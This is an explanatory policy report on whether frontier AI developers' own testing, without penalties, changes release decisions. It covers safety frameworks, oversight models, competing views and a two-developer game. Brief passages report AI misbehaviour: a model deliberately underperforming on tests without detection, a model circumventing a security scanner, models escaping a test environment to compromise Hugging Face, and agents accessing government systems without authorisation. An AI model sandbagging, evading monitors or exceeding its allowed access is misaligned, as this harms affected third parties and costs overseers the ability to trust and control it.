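# Does Self-Assessment Without Penalties Change Frontier AI Release Decisions?

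## Release decisions, self-assessment and penalties

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Before offering a new model to the public, they usually test it for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They then decide what to do with the model, which is called the release decision. Self-assessment means that the developer tests its own model and judges the results, or controls whoever does. Outside evaluation is testing by a body that the developer does not own, such as a government institute or a non-profit group.

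A penalty is a fine, an order, the loss of a permission or a legal liability that a company faces for failing or skipping an assessment. Lost sales and a damaged reputation can hurt a company just as much, but no authority imposes them, so they count separately.

Many developers test their models under a safety framework, a company's published rules for which safeguards its test results require and when to halt development or release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Nine set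 conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Cohere's framework had neither. Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR counted.

### From training to monitoring

A model passes through much the same stages at each large developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these stages in some detail. But the company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

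The first decisions come during training, when two of OpenAI's capability thresholds matter. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. Company leaders can also stop training for other reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models headed for release, and a hold on its largest planned run, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards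 safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and described the standard of aviation and nuclear power as something to work towards.

Testing begins during training and continues after it. Capability tests measure what a model can do for a user who tries hard to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, describes three common designs:

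- In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for instance, they may look no further.
- In a bottleneck assessment, they look for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.
- In a threat simulation, novices attempt a mock version of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers compare their rates of success.

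Developers tend to use more demanding tests when simpler ones cannot rule out danger. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. It adds expert testing where it wants more evidence. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a refusal would hide an ability. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools and prompts may later improve the same model's performance.

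Alignment tests measure whether a model tends to stay within its instructions and permissions, and whether it tends to deceive. OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, before its own staff could use the model, and a failure would have blocked that use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. The company had seen this mostly when Astra was instructed to do so, but a developer that relies on its own tests has to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming on them.

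Most of the testers work for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends an appropriate separation between the people who assess a model and the people who build it, but outsiders cannot always tell how far a company follows that advice. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

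Next the company compares the results with its thresholds. At OpenAI, staff send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. A model meets the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test score settles what counts as meaningful, so OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It can also use this discretion to be cautious. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold numerically, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress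 that is plausibly due to automated research. But the company concedes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

A company can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it adds safeguards it considers sufficient. To limit misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or give its riskier abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. To limit harm from a model that misbehaves by itself, the developer can restrict the model's permissions and have people or other AI systems watch its actions. OpenAI's staff describe these measures and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group may then recommend release, request further tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions.

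OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve. Neither company's rules give a government or an outside evaluator a vote.

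The public usually learns about the tests from a system card (or model card), a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and the reasons for its decision, with any redactions it thinks necessary. A card normally comes out at launch, so readers' criticism arrives too late to stop that launch. The card may also change afterwards. OpenAI (2026) twice added material to the Astra card in the month of release, including results on updated alignment tests. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and every three to six months it publishes a broader Risk Report that can cover models used only inside the company.

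After launch, developers monitor how people use the model and how it behaves. A bad finding can lead them to ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw access. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside users let Astra operate tools. In September 2026 it also adopted a voluntary procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning cases. Monitoring gives a developer far less control if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the company.

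### Forms of the release decision

A developer can release a model as planned, delay it, add safeguards first, restrict access, keep the model for internal use, or cancel it. Developers often combine several of these options. For example, a company might delay a model for a month to improve its refusals, then release it to everyone but limit one set of abilities to approved customers.

Counting models as "released" or "not released" can miss limits on access, delays and cancellations. Astra counts as released, yet OpenAI planned to open its most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to other defenders later. A delayed model also counts as released once it comes out, whether the delay lasted a week or half a year. A cancelled model may be left out of the count because the public may never hear that it existed.

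Internal use makes the simple count even less informative. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff have it, particularly if they let it write code or run experiments with little supervision. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by misaligned models to come mostly from systems used heavily within AI companies, where they could influence the training and testing of their successors. OpenAI stopped using one new model internally after it worked around the company's controls. OpenAI reported that in one case the model wrote openly, in its comments and reasoning, that it was circumventing a security scanner. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's current guidance, therefore treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

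To tell whether a test affected a release decision, one has to know when each group of users got the model, which abilities they got, and what safeguards came with those abilities.

### Four questions about oversight

A name such as "commitment" or "framework" is a poor guide to how strict a set of AI testing rules is. The rules are easier to tell apart by who tests the model, who sees the result, who decides on release, and what follows from a breach. The table compares one example of each main type on these four points. The licensing example comes from medicine, where the division of roles is clear and familiar.

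| Type and example | Who tests | Who sees the result | Who decides on release | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework: Anthropic's scaling policy | The company, sometimes with outside help | Staff, board and trust; the public sees a redacted version | The company | Internal investigation and correction; the policy sets no legal penalty |
| Government pledge: the Seoul commitments of 2024 | The company, sometimes with outside help | Whoever the company chooses to inform, beyond what it has promised to publish | The company | Public criticism; no legal penalty |
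| Self-testing tool: Singapore's AI Verify software | The company | The company, unless it shares the report | The company | Nothing, since use is voluntary |
| Disclosure law: California's SB 53 | The company, sometimes with outside help | The public, in redacted reports; state officials receive some further information | The company | Civil fines |
| Licensing regime: US approval of new medicines | The manufacturer, under official rules | The regulator, in full; the public, in part | The regulator | Refusal of approval; seizure, court orders or prosecution for unlawful sale |

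In every row, the company that makes the product does or arranges at least part of the testing. A drug manufacturer, for example, pays for and runs the trials of its own medicine. Self-assessment can therefore coexist with severe penalties, and the medicine row differs from the others mainly in who decides on release. SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a middle case. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer can be fined for breaking that framework, but it writes the thresholds itself, and no official has to approve a release.

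A company may still face consequences for ignoring the company frameworks, pledges and testing tools in these entries. Business customers may refuse to buy a model whose maker skipped its tests, and investors may worry about lawsuits after an accident. Courts can treat a false public statement about safety as deception, even if the company made it voluntarily. Lawmakers may also turn a common practice into a legal duty, as has already happened with safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

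Voluntary and legal rules now overlap within a single company. Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI also has separate documents, the voluntary Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the top two tiers for cyberattacks in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so the same test result can count under both. For large developers subject to the Californian law, few releases since January 2026 are clean examples of testing without penalties.

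## Three views on whether unenforced self-assessment works

Most people in this debate accept that developers run real tests. They disagree about what makes a developer act on a bad result when no authority can punish it for carrying on. There are three main answers:

- On the reputation view, self-interest is enough, because a dangerous release would drive away customers and staff, unsettle investors and invite lawsuits.
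- On the competition view, tests change documents and safeguards at the margin, but restraint gives way when a rival is ahead.
- On the verification view, self-assessment works when outsiders can check it and something follows from a failure.

The dispute is mainly about flagged models. A model is flagged if a test result is a reason, under the developer's own rules, to hold, restrict or protect it.

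### The reputation view

The case for relying on developers is that they built the model and know it well, can test it without its safeguards, and can revise their rules quickly when a new danger appears. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, welcomed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023). It favoured such "soft law" because companies and officials can refine it much faster than legislation. Even Gallagher, a critic of self-assessment, grants in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies had "the deepest technical understanding of their systems".

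The next premise is that a harmful release hurts a developer even if nobody fines it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has built a strategy on this idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an attempt to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". His follow-up essay, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

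If both premises are true, a developer can recognise a dangerous model and has a motive to withhold it, so its own assessment decides whether the model is released. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took this position in September 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported him saying that the company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly on alignment tests.

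The Trump administration has made self-regulation its official policy. In September it agreed to a "morally binding" Joint Commitment with six companies, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that although officials publicly resisted "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States), they stepped in twice in one summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

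The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, partly holds this view. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the pact "in many ways a positive step". A week later Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. His colleague Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would limit new governance to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules blocks important development. But in August, after reports that the White House would not publish its voluntary testing framework, Londoño asked how people would know that the models had no major misalignment issues. He also complained, in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026),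 that neither the tests nor their results would be public.

Company leaders no longer ask the public to rely on their restraint alone. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He can still defend Anthropic's record, since an executive may trust their own company to hold back a dangerous model but doubt that a competitor would.

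### The competition view

Jasper Jackson of Transformer, an AI policy publication, wrote *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) the day after news broke of the Astra cancellation. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for its decision but called it "idiotic" to count on frontier companies to keep deciding that way.

Jackson argues that the developer with the best model on the market profits from it, so delay costs money. OpenAI's users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He adds that one company's restraint creates an opening for the others, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which he considered behind, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns. Since no government can refuse a release, the only check on one is the company's good intentions. He concludes that a company may make the right decision one week and the wrong one the next.

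Gallagher, of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, adds that the company that profits from a release also writes the rule and judges whether it has complied. The company can therefore reinterpret or rewrite a rule that has become expensive. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard their frameworks once the frameworks became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

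Two people at Anthropic have described the pressure. Holden Karnofsky helped design the company's scaling policy. An early version could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building, and he said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher treats these remarks as the most revealing evidence available. Both men know how the decisions were made, but they were explaining why their company had loosened its policy, and pressure from competitors was a convenient explanation.

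Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful. Weaker commitments make a bad release easier, but they are not evidence that one took place.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, shares the premise about incentives. In a *Harvard Expert* interview (Farrar, 2026), he called the market incentives and talk of a race with China "very problematic and unsettling", and urged policymakers to create better incentives and means of accountability. Unlike Jackson, he did not say that voluntary tests fail when a rival is ahead.

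Supporters of this view can accept that tests have some effect. A longer system card or a better filter for dangerous requests costs much less than a missed launch, so a developer may readily provide either. The Astra cancellation is harder to explain, because OpenAI gave up a launch while its competitors were ready to take its customers, and the news came out the day before its developer conference. If supporters treat every such case as luck and every risky release as proof, no evidence could count against their view. To make it testable, they have to specify when restraint will fail, for instance after a rival has released a comparable model.

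### The verification view

Some people want to keep self-assessment but check it, under the slogan "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report calls this combination "flexibility with independent accountability".

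The approach comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that transparency alone is insufficient because companies can distort public understanding of the evidence, as tobacco companies did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, used this argument against SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It warned that, without a robust requirement for third-party verification, officials might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

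The last premise is that a failed check must have consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. These premises imply that self-assessment will reliably affect releases only where a developer expects others to discover a breach and act on it.

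People who accept this conclusion still disagree about what should happen after a failure. Under SB 53, a developer may face a fine but still decides whether to release the model. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that can block releases from the day it opens. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would start with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory later.

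#### Hassabis's proposed standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis published his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American securities firms under federal oversight. The AI equivalent would also get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

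The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". It would test those models for dangerous abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to bypass safety guardrails. At first it would consult developers when writing the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train their models to pass. Startups and universities whose models scored below the thresholds would be exempt.

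Under the plan, developers would first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body of this kind, Rubio-Licht reported.

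The first stage would let outsiders look at a model but give them no power over its release, so only the second would meet the conditions of the verification view. According to Lawfare, FINRA differs from voluntary self-regulation in having a legal basis, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry body, has none of these. Hassabis expects the second stage to follow "quickly", but that depends on someone declaring the tests good enough, and he does not say who would.

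Critics have raised several objections to this plan and similar ones. Axios reported fears that the rules would entrench large developers, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle certification. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the companies coordinate without breaching competition law. In response, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing rules for everyone. Huamani and Chan reported that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said such evaluators remain a "company-controlled" measure until companies settle and publish the details. Gallagher objects that if the standard is undemanding, an audit will only confirm that the company met it.

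### Whether penalties discourage candour

Opponents of penalties can argue that fines would damage the self-assessment that already exists. SB 53, for example, fines a developer for breaking its own safety framework. The developer can avoid a fine by following the framework, but it can also write vaguer rules that are harder to break, test less so that fewer results trigger a rule, or disclose less so that officials discover fewer breaches. The last three responses make no model safer and leave the public knowing less.

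Anthropic's behaviour gives this argument some support. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher found it significantly less detailed than the company's voluntary scaling policy, because it set out levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic did not submit for legal compliance.

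That is what one would expect if the threat of a fine makes companies vaguer. But two months later, Anthropic also dropped its core commitment to pause development from its voluntary policy, so fear of fines cannot be the whole explanation. Gallagher herself blames the law's weak minimum standards, which a company can meet with a vague document.

Karnofsky's remark about pressure also applies to the candour argument. The halt in Anthropic's old policy was the company's own rule, but it still gave staff a reason to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Any expensive consequence creates that temptation, whether a court or the company imposes it. Removing fines would not remove the temptation unless companies also stopped holding back models that failed their tests.

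Evidence on disclosure is thin and points both ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, contrasts this with American state laws, which may be poorly suited to such events. A legal duty to report did not keep OpenAI silent in that case. But when its agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly told officials nothing for weeks, according to Jackson. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concludes that voluntary reports are insufficient and wants compulsory reporting with powers to investigate.

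The candour argument is strongest against a law that punishes a company for bad test results or for breaking rules it can rewrite itself. It is weaker against a law that sets minimum tests and punishes a company for skipping them or hiding the results, because the company is then better off being honest.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows where the three views differ. Developers A and B each have a flagged model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it or hold it back. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for the developer, counting both profit and the risk of an accident.

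| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back. A gets 1 more by releasing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither released. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

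Suppose that releasing a flagged model also lowers a developer's payoff by *C*. Releasing alone is worth 4 − *C*, and releasing together is worth 2 − *C* to each developer. If *C* is above 1, holding back is better whatever the other developer does, and both get 3. If *C* is below 1, both still release.

On the reputation view, lost trust, lawsuits and worried investors already bring *C* above 1. On the competition view, they do not. The verification view makes *C* depend on whether anyone notices the breach. If outsiders notice with probability *p*, and a known breach costs the developer *R* in reputation and *F* in fines, then the expected cost is

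*C* = *p* × (*R* + *F*).

Suppose there are no fines and a known breach would cause a reputational loss of 3. If outsiders notice one breach in four, the expected loss is 0.75 and the developer releases. If they notice half of all breaches, the expected loss is 1.5 and it holds back. Better checks can change the decision without any legal penalty, provided that customers and investors care about what the checks reveal. If they don't, *R* is close to zero and deterrence has to come from the fine.

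The candour argument also fits the formula. Adding a fine of 2 to the first case raises the cost of a known breach to 5. If the developer responds by disclosing so little that outsiders notice only one breach in eight, the expected cost falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and the fine makes a release more attractive. If outsiders still notice one in four, the expected cost rises to 1.25, and the fine makes a release less attractive.

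Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between developers and favoured voluntary commitments over blanket sanctions on risky behaviour. But developers in their model faced sanctions if they broke a commitment, so the result gives little support to pledges without penalties.

### Where the game departs from the industry

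In the game, a developer gains the same amount from releasing whether or not its rival releases. The competition view concerns a rival that is already ahead, which may change the gain. Suppose releasing is worth an extra 0.5 to a developer while its rival holds back but an extra 2 once the rival has released, and the harm to its reputation is 1. Each developer then holds back if it expects the other to hold back, and releases if it expects the other to release. Concern for reputation would restrain them only until one of them released. The harm to reputation may also shrink, since people may blame a company less for releasing what its competitor already sells. A record of restraint by leading companies would therefore be weak evidence of how they would act if they fell behind.

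The game also gives both developers the same reputational loss, but one company may depend on its reputation for safety much more than another. If only A faces a loss of 2, A holds back, B releases, and A ends up with 1 while B gets 4. This helps explain why executives who say they would hold back anyway still ask for rules that bind their competitors. Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic's old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The problem gets harder with more developers, since one that does not care about its reputation can be enough to pressure the rest.

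Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. If A and B play many rounds and each will hold back until the other releases, releasing first earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 throughout. Holding back is the better plan if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before it. Restraint can then survive without an outside penalty, but only if each company can see what the other has done. Restraint is also less likely if one company expects a single model to give it a decisive lead, because later rounds would then matter little.

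A live test began on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest training plans by at least six weeks. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing two industry-wide safety principles, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ. A company gives up less by proposing a principle than by delaying a model, and it is too early to tell whether competitors will match the delay.

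The reactions to that announcement also raise doubts about the game's assumption that concern for reputation can only discourage release. InfoQ quotes users who mocked both companies, including one who hoped that Google would crush them. Jackson saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems. Angry comments are weak evidence of what most customers will buy, but if delay drives away more customers than danger does, concern for reputation encourages release. Lawsuits are a steadier deterrent because they do not depend on what customers want. Amodei wants to preserve companies' existing liability for harm but says that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

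Another simplification in the game is that holding a model back makes it safe. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models behind the summer's cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites had not been released. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor, so it may lose less by waiting than it does in the game. Amodei has proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

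The game also treats the flag as a fixed fact, but a company under pressure may avoid choosing between its rule and a release by deciding that the model did not cross the threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Without outside checks, the developer's own staff must first decide whether something looks wrong.

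### Factual questions that divide the views

The game cannot show how large the costs of a dangerous release really are. Several questions about what developers have done would help to settle the matter:

- Have developers held back flagged models when this cost them sales or a lead, and when no official was pressing them to do so? Regular cases would favour the reputation view. If nearly all the delays were short and cheap, the competition view would gain.
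- Did the test results cause those decisions, or would the company have delayed the model anyway because it was unfinished, unreliable or too expensive to run?
- What did developers do when a rival had already released a comparable model? The competition view implies that they relaxed their thresholds or reinterpreted their results more often in those periods.
- Could outsiders tell that a company had broken its own rules, and did customers, investors or officials then make it pay? If companies behaved no better under close observation, the verification view would be in trouble.
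- When companies came under legal penalties, did they write vaguer rules, test less and disclose less than similar companies that faced none?

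## How to tell whether a test changed a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June, gets a bad test result in May and releases the model in August. The test may have caused the delay, but the model may also have been unfinished, or the company may have lacked the computing power to serve it. To show that the test changed the release, one has to establish four things:

- The developer had a plan for the model: when it would come out, who would get it and with what safeguards.
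- A test gave a result that counted against the plan.
- The developer then changed the plan.
- It would not have made that change without the result.

Dated records can settle the first three. The fourth depends on what the developer would have done with the model had there been no self-assessment, which nobody can observe. Wang (2026) describes this as a serious problem for case studies in general, because a causal claim seems to need evidence of what would have happened otherwise, and researchers can observe only what happened.

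Social scientists draw causal conclusions from single cases using a method called process tracing. They list the possible explanations, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces. The political scientist James Mahoney analyses several tests they use, including the "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to survive, although its rivals may pass too. For example, a bad test result can explain a change to a release plan only if the company's leaders learned of the result before they made the change.

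A "smoking gun" is stronger evidence. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate public programmes, finding one strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find one only weakens it. Minutes showing that executives postponed a launch because of a biology test would be a smoking gun. A lack of such minutes in public proves little, since companies rarely publish their minutes. BetterEvaluation notes that evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rarely available.

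The counterfactual is harder to apply when either of two causes would have stopped the release on its own. If a developer decides on Monday to hold a model because of a test, and on Tuesday a government forbids its release, the public would not have got the model even without the test. The test changed the developer's decision but not the model's availability.

The answer also depends on whether one compares the release with what would have happened without the test or without the pledge to test. If a company would have tested its models anyway, a test may change a release even though the pledge changed nothing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report what they had done for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they had acted differently than they would have "absent making such commitments".

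### Rival explanations for a delay

Six other causes could produce a delay that looks like a response to a test. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Rival explanation | Signs that it caused the delay | Signs that the test did |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished product | Engineers were still fixing ordinary faults, and related features slipped too | The model had passed its quality checks, and the remaining work concerned the flagged ability |
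| Shortage of computing power | The company also rationed its older models, and the launch followed new capacity | The company limited only the risky abilities, and the launch followed a better test result |
| Recent incident | The company also restricted models that had tested well | Models that tested well came out on time after the same incident |
| Government pressure | Officials intervened before the plan changed, and access widened when they agreed | The company changed the plan before officials knew of the result |
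| Publicity | The company announced the delay loudly and gave up little, because no launch was near | The company gave up contracts or a launch that it had already prepared |
| Legal advice | The delay applied only where a particular law or lawsuit did | The delay applied everywhere and ended after a retest |

A release decision can have several causes at once. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the week after it paused training of its most advanced models and the day before a White House meeting on AI. OpenAI had also recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

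The restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos has even more possible causes. Anthropic gave safety as its main reason, but Gizmodo thought that limits on computing power were probably at least as important. *Behold Mythos!* reported that some observers suspected Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. In June 2026 the company withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Later that month the government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It would therefore be wrong to count the whole period of restricted access as an effect of Anthropic's tests.

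Some of these causes may result from the test. A lawyer may advise a company to wait because a bad result on file would hurt the company in court, or officials may intervene because the company showed them the result. In those cases, the test still caused the delay. Ruling it out would require showing that the lawyer or officials would have acted the same way without the result.

### Grades of evidence

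Evidence is strong when it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose a release was delayed, and a test result and a shortage of computing power seem equally likely to be the cause. A company that delayed because of a test would mention safety perhaps 95% of the time. A company short of computing power might mention safety 60% of the time, because it sounds better. If the company mentions safety, the probability that the test was the cause rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. Now suppose investigators would find minutes that list the test as the reason in 50% of the cases where it was the cause and in 2% of the others. Finding such minutes would raise the probability from 50% to 96%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a statement that is probably honest can still be weak evidence.

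**Company statements** are the weakest grade of evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, its product head Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in those safeguards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei said in October, while defending Anthropic's record, that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. Both executives know why the company acted, but both had a reason to cite safety. A statement is stronger evidence if it goes against the company's interest, such as an admission that a delay had nothing to do with safety.

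**A dated release plan** lets outsiders measure a delay. If a developer told customers in April that a model would arrive in June, they can see how far the date moved. But software is often late, and if a quarter of the models that pass their tests also miss their dates, a delay after a bad result could easily have another cause. A plan is more useful when it also lists the intended users and safeguards. A shortage of engineers can delay a release, but it would hardly explain why a company blocked only questions about viruses.

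**A rule written before the result** is better evidence, because readers can use it to predict what the company will do if the test matters. Medical trials show how much committing in advance can change results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, none of the researchers had publicly registered in advance which outcome would decide whether the treatment worked, and 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit. After 2000, all of the researchers had registered this outcome, and only 2 of 25 trials (8%) found a significant benefit.

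Other things, such as the supply of promising drugs, may also have changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole fall. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that changing a trial's main outcome was associated with reporting a significant result.

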